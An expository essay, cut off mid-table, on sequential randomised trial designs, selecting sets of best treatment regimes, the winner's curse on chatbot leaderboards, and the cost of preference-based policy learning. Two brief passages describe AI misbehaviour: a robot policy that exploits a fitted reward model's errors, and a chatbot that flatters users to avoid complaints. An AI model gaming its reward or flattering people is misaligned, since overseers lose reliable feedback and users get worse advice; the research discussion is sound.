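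Lavori and Dawson (2000), in *A design for testing clinical strategies*, proposed an early version of such a trial, in which a biased coin chooses each new treatment and the patient's response so far sets the bias. They argued that this is closer to ordinary practice than a fixed plan, which patients with chronic illnesses often abandon. In *Dynamic treatment regimes* (2004), they contrasted randomising patients among whole regimes at the start with randomising them at each decision. Both methods ensure that nothing hidden influenced the choice of treatment, which an analyst of hospital records can only assume.

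Murphy (2005), in *An experimental design for the development of adaptive treatment strategies*, credits them with the idea and provides a standard analysis and a sample-size formula for it. Murphy saw a SMART as a way to develop a good regime, which a separate trial would then compare with standard care.

### Why early results can pick the wrong first treatment

Running one trial to find the best first treatment and another to find the best follow-up can miss the best regime, because the effect of the follow-up can depend on the first treatment. Murphy's running example is treatment for alcohol dependence. Patients start with either medication or cognitive behavioural therapy, and those who respond then get telephone monitoring, with or without counselling. Therapy may teach people how to use counselling, so counselling could help after therapy but add nothing after medication.

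Here are some invented figures for that case. The scores are the percentage of days without drinking.

| First treatment | Share who respond | Responders, monitoring only | Responders, monitoring and counselling | Non-responders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | 60% | 70 | 70 | 40 |
| Therapy | 50% | 70 | 85 | 40 |

Therapy followed by counselling scores 0.5 × 85 + 0.5 × 40 = 62.5, higher than any regime that starts with medication. This is despite medication having more early responders and scoring higher than therapy, 58 to 55, when all responders get only monitoring.

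Randomising the follow-up and then ignoring it doesn't solve the problem. If half of the responders get counselling, therapy averages 58.75 and looks slightly better than medication, but if only a quarter do, it averages 56.9 and looks worse. Murphy makes the general point that a comparison of first treatments that averages over the follow-ups depends on the randomisation probabilities, which the researchers chose.

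The best follow-up can depend on the first treatment even if the first treatment doesn't change how patients respond to the follow-up. In another of Murphy's examples, half of the patients lead structured lives and half chaotic ones, and nobody records which. Among non-responders, stepping up the treatment gives a score of 30 for structured patients and 10 for chaotic ones, while switching gives 20 and 15. Medication fails for 30% of both types. Therapy fails for 10% of structured patients and 50% of chaotic ones, so it also fails for 30% overall.

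| | Switch | Step up |
|---|---|---|
| Did not respond to medication | 17.5 | 20 |
| Did not respond to therapy | 15.8 | 13.3 |

Five-sixths of the people for whom therapy failed lead chaotic lives, compared with half of those for whom medication failed. Doctors should therefore step up treatment after medication and switch after therapy. The two first treatments have identical response rates, and only a trial that observes every combination of first and second treatment would reveal the difference. (It doesn't follow that medication is the better start, because therapy's responders are more often people with structured lives and may do better later.)

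### Regimes that share patients

In the 400-patient trial, the 80 people who responded to A followed two regimes at once, because neither regime would have changed their treatment. Let p be the response rate, R the average score of responders, S the average of non-responders who switched and M the average of those who took more A. The difference between the two regimes is

[ pR + (1 − p)S ] − [ pR + (1 − p)M ] = (1 − p)(S − M)

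Here the difference is 0.6 × (6 − 4) = 1.2. The responders' scores cancel out, so if the trial happened to recruit unusually healthy responders, both estimates would be too high by the same amount and the difference would not change.

The two estimates are therefore correlated. With n patients starting on A and a standard deviation of σ within each group, their covariance is

p² × σ² / (number of responders) + p(1 − p)/n × (R − S)(R − M)

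The first term comes from chance variation in the responders' scores. The second comes from chance variation in how many people respond, which also moves both estimates in the same direction because responders do better than either group of non-responders. With σ = 2, the terms are 0.008 and 0.029, and the correlation is 0.59.

The two regimes have standard errors of 0.23 and 0.27. If the estimates were independent, their difference would have a standard error of 0.36, but the actual figure is 0.23. Suppose a trial instead assigned 100 patients to each regime at the start and compared the plain averages of the two groups. The standard error would be 0.45, and the trial would need almost four times as many patients for the same precision. Most of this loss would come from the analysis, because responders in both groups have had identical treatment and the analyst could have pooled them.

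Regimes that start with different drugs have no patients in common, so their estimates are uncorrelated. Murphy therefore gives one test statistic for these regimes and another for regimes that start with the same drug. The first adds the variances of the two estimates. The second takes the difference patient by patient, which removes the noise the two estimates share.

### Finding the set of best regimes

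Picking the regime with the highest estimate ignores the chance that another one is actually better. Testing every pair of regimes is safer but needs a lot of data. Artman, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2018), in *Power Analysis in a SMART Design*, plan trials around a compromise called multiple comparisons with the best, which produces a set of regimes that cannot be distinguished from the best one using the trial's data.

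The analyst first estimates the value of every embedded regime, by weighting or with a doubly robust estimator, along with the standard error of each difference, allowing for shared patients. Regime i then stays in the set if, for every other regime j,

estimate of i ≥ estimate of j − cᵢ × (standard error of the difference)

The cut-off cᵢ is the number that would keep regime i in the set 95% of the time if all the regimes were equally good. Equality is the worst case, so the truly best regime stays in with at least 95% probability whatever the true values are. cᵢ has no simple formula when the estimates are correlated, so a computer finds it by simulation.

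Suppose a trial of 600 patients gave the same averages as the trial of 400. The cut-offs would be about 2.1.

| Regime | Estimate | Gap to the leader | Standard error of the gap | Ratio | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then switch | 7.6 | | | | Yes |
| B, then switch | 7.2 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 1.7 | Yes |
| B, then more B | 7.0 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 2.5 | No |
| A, then more A | 6.4 | 1.2 | 0.19 | 6.4 | No |

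With four regimes, each is compared with three others, whereas testing every pair takes six comparisons. With eight regimes, each is compared with seven others, and testing every pair takes 28. Fewer comparisons allow a lower cut-off. Testing all six pairs would require a cut-off ratio of about 2.6, which is too high to separate "B, then more B" from the leader.

A doctor can choose within the set on other grounds, such as cost, allergies or what the patient's insurance covers. But a regime can be in the set without being as good as the best one. A trial of 20 patients would probably put all four regimes in the set, because there would be too little data to distinguish them.

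### Two addiction trials

Artman and colleagues applied the method to EXTEND, a trial of 250 people being treated for alcohol problems. Everyone started on naltrexone, a drug that blunts the pleasure of drinking. The trial first randomised participants to one of two definitions of failure, either two or five heavy drinking days within eight weeks. Those who failed either switched to a behavioural programme or added it to the drug. The others continued naltrexone, with or without telephone support. These three choices, with two options each, make eight embedded regimes.

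The outcome was a craving score, where lower is better. Doubly robust estimates ranged from 7.65 to 10.03, and the method excluded the two worst regimes, but with plain weighting it excluded none. The published covariance matrix implies correlations between the doubly robust estimates of −0.17 to 0.94, so treating the regimes as eight separate groups would have been badly wrong.

The study defines power as the chance of excluding every regime that is worse than the best by at least a chosen margin. With a margin of 2 points, Artman and colleagues found:

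| | Plain weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Power with 250 people | 27% | 46% |
| People needed for 80% power | 717 | 482 |

The comparison slightly favours the doubly robust method because it had fewer regimes to exclude. Two regimes were 2 or more points behind by its estimates, compared with three by the weighting estimates. Both columns are also based on the assumption that the gaps observed in the trial are the true ones.

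To plan a new trial, researchers have to guess the variances and correlations. In one simulated design, about 100 people appeared to be enough when every variance was set to 1 and every correlation to 0, but the trial needed 400 to 450. The assumed variances must have caused the underestimate, because higher correlations generally increase power, so ignoring them would have made the estimate too large. Artman and colleagues recommend estimating the variances and correlations from a pilot trial.

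*Bayesian Set of Best Dynamic Treatment Regimes and Sample Size Determination* (Artman, Ertefaie and colleagues, 2020) avoids the correlation matrix when the outcome is a success or a failure. Each group of patients with the same treatment history gets its own probability of success. With a uniform prior, for example, 8 successes among 20 patients give a Beta(9, 13) distribution for that probability. The program draws a value for every group and every response rate, combines them into regime values with the g-formula, and repeats this many times. Regimes that share a group share its draw, so the simulated values already account for the correlations between regimes. A regime leaves the set of best regimes if its odds of success are credibly below those of the best regime, after an adjustment for the number of comparisons.

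They applied this method to data from 148 people in ENGAGE, a trial on alcohol and cocaine dependence. These people had not engaged with treatment by the second week. Interviewers encouraged half of them to attend an intensive outpatient programme and offered the other half a choice of treatments. After eight weeks, the trial randomised people who still were not attending to either an offer of that choice or no further care. Participants counted as successes if they were in the quarter with the fewest days of drinking and cocaine use.

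| Start | If still not attending | Estimated success rate | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient programme | Offer a choice | 38% | Yes |
| Outpatient programme | No further care | 41% | Yes |
| Choice of treatments | Offer a choice | 19% | No |
| Choice of treatments | No further care | 22% | No |

The trial had a power of about 57%. It would have needed about 250 people for 80% power and 350 for 90%. We can learn a good deal from the result about how to start but little about what to do next, because each pair of regimes with the same start differs by only 3 points.

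The uniform prior can bias estimates in small trials. In simulations with 100 people and eight regimes, it biased the estimate of one regime's success rate by 4 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for a standard regression method. With 400 people, the bias fell to about 1 point.

### How many patients a trial needs

Murphy's formula covers the simplest case, which is to compare two regimes that start differently. If every patient faces two options at each of two stages, the total number of patients is

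n = 2 × (z_α/2 + z_β)² × 4 / δ²

where δ is the difference in standard deviations and the z terms depend on the chosen error rates. The 4 is there because each regime matches only a quarter of the patients. Murphy sets both error rates at 10%, since missing a promising regime at this stage is worse than pursuing a false lead. A difference of 0.25 standard deviations then requires 1,097 people, 0.5 requires 275 and 0.75 requires 122. An ordinary trial of just two regimes would need half as many, but the SMART provides data on eight.

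Embedded regimes depend only on whether the patient responded. A better regime might also use age, side effects or how reliably the patient takes the drug. Researchers usually look for such a regime in an exploratory analysis after the trial, because they assume that designing the trial to find one would require far too many patients. *Sample Size Calculations for SMARTs* (Rose, Laber and colleagues, 2019) shows that this assumption is often wrong.

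They consider two aims. One is to prove that the best tailored regime beats standard care, with enough patients to detect an advantage of η. The other is for the regime estimated from the trial to come within ε of the best possible. Under fairly strong assumptions, the numbers needed are

n = (σ²/η²) × (z_power + z_α)²  and  n = (σ²/ε²) × z_confidence²

where σ measures how variable the estimated value of the best regime is. In their simulations, the best fixed sequence of treatments always beats standard care by 1 point, and the best tailored regime adds the amount in the left-hand column. The power is 90%, and the estimated regime has to be within 0.3 points of the optimum with 90% probability.

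| Gain from tailoring | Test the best fixed sequence | Test the best tailored regime | Estimate a nearly optimal regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74 | 130 | 277 |
| 0.5 | 111 | 124 | 263 |
| 1 | 151 | 134 | 285 |
| 2 | 251 | 165 | 352 |

When tailoring matters a lot, testing the tailored regime takes fewer patients than testing the fixed one. The fixed sequence needs more because it suits some people much better than others, which spreads out the results. The formula uses an advantage of 1 point in every row, so the larger advantage does not contribute to this difference.

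These figures assume that the researchers know σ. Rose and colleagues also estimated it from a pilot of 50 patients, in a setting that broke their assumptions and where tailoring added nothing. The resulting trials averaged 78 patients and had a power of only 72%. A more cautious method, which assumes much less, required an average of 312 to 382 patients to test the tailored regime in the table's settings. Between 6% and 42% of the simulated pilots showed no benefit over standard care, and for those pilots the method gave no finite sample size.

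Newer work addresses survival times and missing data, which these formulas leave out. Many trials measure how long patients survive, and Tsiatis and Davidian (2024) present a test of whether survival differs among embedded regimes, with any number of stages, in *A generalized logrank-type test for comparison of treatment regimes*. Patients also miss appointments, and in a SMART a missing record of response leaves it unclear which regimes the patient followed. Xu, De Silva and colleagues (2025) study how to find the best regime by Q-learning when data are missing, in *Optimising dynamic treatment regimens using sequential multiple assignment randomised trials data*. A common remedy is multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with plausible values and combines the results.

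### The winner's curse

The estimate for the top-ranked regime is usually too high, as in the earlier example of two equally good treatments, because a regime comes first partly through luck. This bias grows with the number of options. If all the options are equally good and their estimates are independent, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by the following amounts on average:

| Options | Excess, in standard errors |
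|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 8 | 1.42 |
| 27 | 2.0 |

With eight regimes and a standard error of 0.7, about the precision of EXTEND, the top-ranked regime would look 1.0 point better than it is. Correlation between the estimates reduces this excess, because errors shared by all the regimes don't change their ranking. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the excess falls to 0.7 points. Reporting a set of best regimes makes doctors less likely to discard a good one, but it doesn't correct the estimate for the top-ranked regime, which requires new patients or a statistical adjustment.

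Public rankings of chatbots have the same problem when a developer can test many versions in private. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) documented 27 private variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. They argued that testing many variants and publishing only the best result distorts the ranking. The site's operator replied that any developer may test variants before release, and that it publishes a score only for the model the developer makes public.

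Some arithmetic helps to judge that reply. If 27 variants are equally good and each collects about 1,200 votes, each score has a standard error of about 10 points on the site's scale. The best score will then be about 20 points too high, which is equivalent to winning 53% of votes against an equal. If the variants' true scores instead differ with a standard deviation of 10 points, the top score will be about 28 points above the average variant, with about half of that lead real and half due to luck. The developer has earned the real half, because choosing the variant that voters like best is a legitimate use of testing.

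Publishing only the released model's score does not by itself remove the bias, since the released model is the one that was lucky. Counting only votes cast after the developer has chosen a model would remove the bias. A rival that submits a single model would still miss out on the 14 real points, but that concerns who gets to run more tests rather than whether the score is accurate.

### A SMART for chatbots

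None of the medical work above applies a SMART to AI feedback, so the design below is an untested inference from it.

Suppose a developer wants to know how a chatbot should handle vague requests. For each one, the chatbot randomly chooses whether to answer at once or ask a clarifying question. If the user complains or rephrases the request, it randomly chooses between rewriting the answer and asking what was wrong with it. Overseers then rate how well each conversation turned out. The trial has four embedded policies, one for each combination of choices, and a conversation with neither a complaint nor a rephrased request counts towards two of them.

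Suppose there are 10,000 conversations, half with each opening, and 20% of users complain. Overseers approve of 90% of the conversations without complaints. After a complaint, they approve of 50% if the chatbot asks what was wrong and 40% if it rewrites the answer. The approval rates of two policies with the same opening then differ by 0.2 × 10 = 2 percentage points. If the developer ran each of the four policies on its own 2,500 conversations and compared plain averages, this difference would be 1.8 standard errors. With shared conversations, it is 3.2 standard errors. Overseers also only have to read the 1,000 conversations with complaints, out of the 5,000 with that opening, to compare those two policies.

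Murphy's warning about early response matters even more here, because a chatbot that flatters people may get fewer complaints and still give worse advice. The developer should therefore judge policies by the final rating and use complaints only to decide when to randomise again. Murphy's rule for balancing the groups also applies. If one opening has two possible follow-ups and the other has only one, two-thirds of the conversations should get the opening with two, so that each policy has the same amount of data.

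Unlike a doctor, a developer can also copy a conversation at the moment of the complaint and generate both follow-ups. An overseer could then compare them, with everything before that point identical. But the user can react to only one of them, so the overseer can judge the next message this way, but not how the rest of the conversation would have gone.

Multiple comparisons with the best would then give the developer a set of policies to choose from, perhaps by cost. This method needs ratings that the developer can average, because comparisons of single conversations can rank policy A above B, B above C, and C above A. The developer should publish a rating of the chosen policy that comes from new conversations.

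## What training by policy comparison costs

To compare two follow-ups in the chatbot trial above, the developer ran 5,000 conversations, but overseers had to read only 1,000 of them. Running episodes and judging them require separate resources, and a method that needs less of one can need far more of the other. A language model can write a thousand conversations in minutes, but people may then need days to read them. In medicine, running episodes takes longer than judging them, because a course of treatment takes sixteen weeks and a doctor can judge the record in minutes.

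### Two policies a tenth of a standard deviation apart

Suppose the returns of two policies are normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ, and the better policy's mean is 0.1σ higher. The difference between one episode of each is also normal, with mean 0.1σ and standard deviation √2 × σ, because the two variances add. The better policy therefore wins a single pairing with probability

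Φ(0.1 / √2) = Φ(0.0707) = 52.8%

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z.

Now let a judge look at n episodes of each policy and pick the batch with the higher average. The difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). For the better policy to win 95% of the time, its lead has to be 1.645 of these standard deviations, so

n = 2 × 1.645² / 0.1² = 541

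Alternatively, the judge can vote on each pair separately and let the majority decide. The better policy's expected share of the votes is 0.0282 above one half, and the variance of a single vote is about ¼, so

n = ¼ × 1.645² / 0.0282² = 851

The ratio between the two figures is about the same for any small gap. The slope of Φ near its centre is 1/√(2π), so a gap of δ standard deviations puts the win probability δ/(2√π) above one half. Averaging then takes 2 × 1.645²/δ² pairs and voting takes π × 1.645²/δ², which is π/2 (about 1.57) times as many. Voting needs more episodes because a vote records only which episode was better, not by how much. Halving the gap quadruples both numbers, as it does when planning a trial.

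The same judge can also compare every episode of one policy with every episode of the other, which needs only 567 episodes from each policy but 567² judgements.

| How the judge compares the policies | Episodes run | Judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Two large batches, averaged perfectly | 1,082 | 1 |
| Batches of ten, majority vote | 1,680 | 84 |
| Separate pairs, majority vote | 1,702 | 851 |
| Every episode against every other | 1,134 | 321,489 |

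If the judge is consistent, sorting all 1,134 episodes from best to worst takes about 10,000 judgements and gives the same information as the last row. This needs 568 fewer episodes than judging separate pairs, but about 9,150 more judgements. Sorting is worthwhile if running an episode costs more than about 16 times as much as judging a pair, as it would with patients but not with chatbots.

The single judgement in the top row looks like a bargain only because of the assumption of perfect averaging. Someone still has to read 1,082 episodes and keep an accurate running impression of both batches. Suppose the judge's impression of the difference between the batches has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05σ. The number of pairs must then satisfy

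2/n + 0.05² = (0.1 / 1.645)²

which gives 1,673 pairs, almost twice as many as voting takes. With an error of 0.1σ, the judge is right at most 84% of the time, however large the batches are. Separate votes have no such ceiling if the errors are independent. A judge whose error on each pair is as large as σ needs 1,276 votes instead of 851, but the errors average out. Software could do the averaging perfectly if each episode had a numerical score, but then nobody would need to ask for preferences.

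### Duels between batches

Zhang and colleagues' training algorithm, batched sequential action dueling, assumes a judge who averages perfectly. It has the judge compare policies that differ in one action in one state, so each judgement assigns credit to one decision. It works in environments with finitely many states and actions and a fixed number of steps, H.

The search works backwards from the last step. In each state at that step, the program holds duels between the available actions until it finds the best one. It then does the same one step earlier, following the winning actions at every later step. The average return after an action is therefore an unbiased estimate of the action's value if the policy acts well from then on. In the two-drug example, the program would decide what to prescribe after each response to each drug before choosing which drug to start with.

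The program records the share of judgements each action has won against each rival, with a margin of error that shrinks as judgements accumulate. It picks a champion at random from the actions that could still be the best, which are those whose upper limit is at least one half against every rival. The challenger is the rival with the highest upper limit against that champion. The program runs M episodes with each of the two actions and asks the judge which batch has the higher average, so each judgement uses 2M visits to the state. The duels in that state end when one action's lower limit is at least one half against every rival. To reach the states it is testing, the program explores in a way that favours rarely visited ones.

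The batch size has to be large enough for the best action to win most of its duels. If returns lie between 0 and D and the best action leads by Δ, then Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded numbers can stray from its mean, gives

P(the best action's batch loses) ≤ exp( −MΔ² / (2D²) )

A batch size of M = 8D²/Δ² brings this down to exp(−4), or 1.8%. The algorithm only needs the best action to win more than half the time, for which 1.4D²/Δ² is enough. Even that can be larger than necessary, because the inequality holds for even the worst distribution of returns. For the gamble described earlier, 8D²/Δ² is 3,951 episodes, but the better action already wins more than half the time with batches of seven.

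With batches of that order, and ignoring logarithmic factors other than the one shown, the number of episodes needed is at most of order

S × A³ × H³ × D² × log(1/δ) / (Δ² × p²)

S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and δ is the accepted risk of ending up with the wrong policy. p is the chance that a policy trying to reach the least accessible state gets there. Halving the gap Δ quadruples the bound, and doubling the number of actions multiplies it by eight.

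The number of judgements needed for each state is of order A² × log(1/δ) / (W − ½)², where W is the best action's chance of winning its closest duel. Large batches push W towards 1, and the number of judgements then hardly depends on the gap Δ. A small gap still requires the developer to run more episodes and the overseer to spend more time reading, but the overseer does not have to make more judgements.

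In the gamble experiment, batches of two and four were too small. Larger batches at first reduced the number of episodes needed, because judgements became clearer, and then increased it, because each judgement used more episodes. The algorithm learned almost as fast as Q-learning that could see the rewards, and faster than two methods that fitted a reward function. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the reward model may be unnecessary. This experiment is weak evidence for that, because a problem with a handful of states gives a reward model almost nothing to generalise across. The bound is also too large to be useful for language models, because A³ alone is 10¹⁵ when the actions are a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

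### Racing several policies

A developer who already has a few candidate policies can race them, dropping the clearly worse ones early and using the remaining episodes to compare the close ones. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel (2009), in *Hoeffding and Bernstein Races for Selecting Policies in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search*, used races inside an evolutionary search, which repeatedly makes random variations of a policy and keeps the best. They put a confidence interval around each policy's average return. To keep three policies out of seven, for example, the program selects a policy once its lower limit is above the upper limits of four others, and drops it once its upper limit is below the lower limits of three others. It runs more episodes only for the undecided policies.

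Busa-Fekete and colleagues replaced the average returns with win rates, so that the race needs only comparisons of episodes. After n episodes of each policy, their program compares every episode of one with every episode of the other and counts an incomparable pair as half a win. With K policies, at most n_max episodes of each and an accepted risk of error δ, the confidence interval is

win rate ± √( ln(2K² × n_max / δ) / (2n) )

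The interval around a win rate narrows in proportion to 1/√n rather than 1/n, because the n² judgements rest on only 2n independent episodes. Once the interval excludes one half, the program treats that pairing as settled. It then selects or drops policies by how many rivals they beat, so it can still proceed when preferences form a cycle. The number of episodes required grows as 1/d², where d is the gap between one half and the policy's win rate closest to it.

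For the two policies in the example above, with n_max at 10,000 and δ at 5%, the interval is narrow enough after about 9,000 episodes of each. This is 16 times the 567 in the table and implies 81 million judgements. The extra episodes are needed for a guarantee that holds throughout the race and for any distribution of returns. Racing takes far fewer episodes when one candidate is much better than the other. If one policy won 80% of pairings, about 80 episodes of each would be enough.

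Busa-Fekete and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cancer treatment lasting six months, in which a policy chooses a dose between 0 and 1 each month. While there is a tumour, the patient's condition changes as follows:

new tumour size = tumour size + 0.1 × toxicity − 1.2 × (dose − 0.5)

new toxicity = toxicity + 0.15 × tumour size + 1.2 × (dose − 0.5)

In the growth terms, neither toxicity nor tumour size counts as less than its starting value. A full dose shrinks the tumour by 0.6 more than a middle dose does, but adds 0.6 more toxicity. The chance of dying in a given month is

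1 − exp( −exp(−4 + tumour size + toxicity) )

or 12.7% if both are 1. The comparison rule puts survival first. If both patients survive, one course of treatment is better only if it is at least as good on both the final tumour size and the highest toxicity. If both die, the two are incomparable, so with a death rate of 85%, at least 72% of pairs say nothing about which policy is better.

Each generation of the search raced seven policies and kept three. After 10,000 training episodes, the researchers tested the result on 300 new virtual patients, and repeated the whole process 100 times. No other method they tried beat the preference race on both tumour size and toxicity. During the first 4,000 episodes, the preference race and another preference-based method kept more patients alive than the reward-based methods did.

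They then made the disease less deadly, so that a patient with a tumour size and toxicity of 1 had a 0.7% chance of dying in a month. Both preference-based methods now did no better than random or constant dosing when scored by the reward function, which gave −60 for a death, but they kept more patients alive than any of the alternatives. The comparison rule and the reward function evidently represented different goals, and only the rule gave survival absolute priority.

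Software did all the judging. A race between seven policies with 100 episodes each, the most that the program allowed, involves 700 episodes and up to 210,000 judgements. APRIL, which fits one score to all the answers, needed about 15 comparisons on a similar simulation.

### Comparing slightly altered policies

A neural network has too many possible settings to compare them all, but a program can still test whether a small change improves the network. Zhang and Ying (2025) turn this test into a training method in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*. "Zeroth-order" means that the program estimates the slope of the value function from differences in value, without calculating derivatives.

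Let θ be the policy's d parameters. The program picks a random direction v of length 1 and creates an altered policy with parameters θ + μv, where μ is a small number. It runs N pairs of episodes, one from each policy, and M people judge every pair. If a share p of them prefer the altered policy's episode, the Bradley-Terry model implies a difference in return of ln( p / (1 − p) ). The program averages these differences over the N pairs and updates the parameters:

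new θ = θ + α × (d/μ) × (average difference) × v

where α sets the size of the step. If the altered policy did worse, the average is negative and the parameters move the other way.

Asking M people about each pair is expensive, but it lets the method optimize value. Pooling all the answers before converting them would show only which policy wins more pairings. Converting each pair's answers first recovers how much better one episode was than the other, as long as the Bradley-Terry model is right. The size of the policy change, μ, is also hard to choose. A tiny change produces a tiny difference in value, which takes many episodes to detect, and the factor d/μ magnifies any error. But a large change no longer measures the slope at the current policy.

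The guarantee requires on the order of d⁸H³/ε⁵ judgements to reach a policy where the squared slope is below ε, and that policy may not be the best one. Doubling the number of parameters, d, multiplies this bound by 256. Zhang and Ying tested the method in a grid world where moves sometimes go the wrong way. They set N and M to 1,000 each, so every update used a million simulated judgements. The final policy had an average return of 1.94, compared with 1.80 for a fitted reward model and 1.71 for a version of DPO that collects new data as it trains.

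In a later version, *Sign-SZPO*, Zhang and Ying have the judge compare batches of D episodes from the two policies. The program takes a majority vote over N such comparisons and moves the parameters towards the winner. It never estimates the size of the difference, so it doesn't need a model of how returns turn into choices. But the judge may be unable to tell apart policies whose values differ by less than about H/√D, where H is now also the highest possible return. Detecting a gap of 1% of that maximum could therefore take batches of around 10,000 episodes. According to the 2024 work on dueling, judging a batch should not be much harder than judging one episode unless the batch is unbearably large. Zhang and Ying now warn that people may not average large batches accurately, and they prefer small ones.

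Their robot experiments used the smallest possible amount of feedback, one pair of single episodes per update. The simulated judge followed either the Bradley-Terry model or a straight-line rule, in which the chance of preferring an episode rises in proportion to its lead. These are the final average returns for two simulated robots, a running cheetah and a one-legged hopper:

| Method | Cheetah, Bradley-Terry | Cheetah, straight line | Hopper, Bradley-Terry | Hopper, straight line |
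|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| 2025 zeroth-order method | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| DPO with new data | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Fitted reward model | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

The 2025 method did slightly better when its assumption about the judge was right and worse when that assumption was wrong. The reward model failed badly because the policy learned to exploit its errors. But these robots move almost deterministically, so one episode shows nearly everything about a policy. The experiment therefore avoids the noise that makes many episodes necessary for comparing policies.

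### What a shared reward model saves

The dueling algorithm can't use judgements about one state to learn about a similar one, and the zeroth-order methods use each set of answers for one update and then discard it. A reward model can use every answer wherever the same features appear.

Suppose a chatbot has ten habits that can each be on or off, such as asking a clarifying question or giving sources. Each habit raises or lowers the return by 0.1σ, and the effects add up. Testing the habits one at a time by separate votes takes 10 × 851 = 8,510 pairs. The developer can instead randomise all ten habits in one episode of each pair and reverse every setting in the other, so that each vote compares "on" with "off" for all ten. The other nine habits add a little noise, which raises the number of pairs needed for 95% confidence about any one habit from 851 to about 890. The developer learns about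 all 1,024 combinations with roughly a tenth of the episodes and judgements.

The saving depends on the habits not interacting. If a clarifying question helps only when the answer is also short, a model with one weight per habit misjudges both habits. The saving comes from the shared model rather than from comparing episodes, and a developer could fit the same ten weights to comparisons of batches.

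Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, give a guarantee for this kind of learning. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Their program starts from a set of old comparisons and keeps a probability distribution over the possible weights and over how the environment responds to actions. In each round it draws two guesses from these distributions, works out the best policy for each guess, runs one episode of each policy and asks which was better. The questions therefore concentrate on policies that might be the best. After K rounds, the expected shortfall from the best policy is at most of order

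√( S² × A × H³ / K )

ignoring logarithms. With 10 states, 3 actions and 5 steps there are 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, deterministic policies, so racing them all is out of the question, but S²AH³ is only 37,500.

In simulations, the shortfall was smaller when the program had more old comparisons and when the rater chose more consistently and knew the true weights more accurately. If a rater's weights are mistaken, more answers from the same rater will not correct them, because those answers reflect the same mistaken weights.

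### When old episodes are enough

Episode comparisons have another advantage, which is that a developer may already have them. A policy comparison usually requires running the new policy, while a reward model can learn from stored episodes. Ren and Xie work out how many are enough. With one numerical score per episode, a learner needs at most on the order of

H⁴ × C / ε²

episodes to come within ε of the best policy. Here each step's reward is between 0 and 1, and C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes an action in some situation and how often the stored episodes do. They also prove that some problems really do need H⁴/ε² episodes, even with good coverage. For comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model, the upper bound has the same form, multiplied by a factor that depends on how sharply choices respond to returns.

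Whether the stored episodes save work depends on coverage. If the old chatbot asked a clarifying question in 2% of conversations and the best policy always asks one, C is at least 50, and the bound is at least 50 times what it would be with perfect coverage. Running the new policy may then take less work than relying on old data.

These results also require the return to be a sum over steps. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options at each, and succeeds only if all 20 choices are right. Random choices succeed in about one episode in a million, and the failures are indistinguishable. Ren and Xie prove that for a task with H steps, a learner needs at least 2ᴴ⁻² stored episodes, or 262,144 when H is 20, to get its average shortfall below one-eighth. Comparing batches of complete episodes doesn't help, because two batches without a success are tied. Backward dueling would need only 20 sets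 of duels, provided the judge can tell whether the remaining steps succeeded. That advantage comes from judging partial episodes, and clips that show whether a single step succeeded would provide it too.

### Which is cheaper

Episode comparisons with a reward model are more efficient than policy comparisons when a few known features matter in many situations, as with the ten habits, or when stored episodes already cover what a good policy would do. They are also more efficient when there are too many possible policies to test individually and human answers are scarce.

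That advantage disappears when a developer only has to choose between two finished chatbots. There is nothing to generalise across, so with the gap in the first example, separate votes still take 851 judgements. Batches of ten reduce this to 84 without running more episodes, though the overseer has to read just as much. Policy comparison then takes less effort if most of the effort goes into answering, for instance because each answer needs a meeting of specialists who have already read the episodes. If most of the effort goes into reading, small batches save almost nothing. Large ones save at most about a third of the reading, and only if the judge averages almost perfectly.

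## Whether people can judge a whole policy

Simulating a judge who averages a thousand episodes perfectly is easy, but real overseers are people. Having them read enough to judge a whole policy is worthwhile only if their judgments of policies differ from their judgments of single episodes and are better. Psychologists have tested whether the two kinds of judgment differ by asking doctors and students to decide for one patient or for many, and by offering people the same bet once or a hundred times.

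### One patient or a thousand

In 1990, the physician Don Redelmeier and the psychologist Amos Tversky gave doctors and students descriptions of hypothetical patients. Some participants decided for one patient and others for a group of comparable patients, and their decisions often differed. Nautilus' *Bias in the ER* (2017), an extract from a book by Michael Lewis, reports that doctors considering an individual were more likely to order extra tests and less likely to ask about organ donation. Students were more likely to recommend a risky treatment with a good average result when deciding for one woman with a blood condition than when deciding for many.

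A doctor who orders a test for each of 1,000 similar patients, one at a time, has followed the policy of testing everyone, so approving each order while rejecting the policy is hard to defend. Redelmeier and Tversky called it odd "to endorse a treatment for every case and reject it in general". They denied that this inconsistency was just another conflict between a patient's interests and society's, such as when antibiotics help one person but breed resistant bacteria.

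Later studies mostly failed to find the difference. In *Further Explorations of Medical Decisions for Individuals and for Groups*, DeKay, Nickerson and colleagues (2000) gave the blood-condition scenario to 1,013 prospective jurors. They varied the number of patients, the wording of the answers, and whether risks appeared as probabilities or frequencies, and none of these significantly affected how strongly people recommended the treatment. When the researchers reduced the answers to yes or no, people who saw the revised wording were more likely to recommend treatment for the group than for the individual, the reverse of the 1990 result.

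In *Are medical treatments for individuals and groups like single-play and multiple-play gambles?*, DeKay, Hershey and colleagues (2006) gave 69 resident physicians and medical students and 99 undergraduates a different task, which was to rank nine invented flu vaccines and the option of no vaccine for either one patient or 1,000. The number of patients again made no significant difference.

They measured the size of the effect by f², the variation that the perspective explains divided by the variation left over. With two groups of equal size, f² is a quarter of the squared difference between their averages, in standard deviations, so the published figures convert easily:

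| Study | f² | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Blood condition, 1990 | 0.045 | 0.42 |
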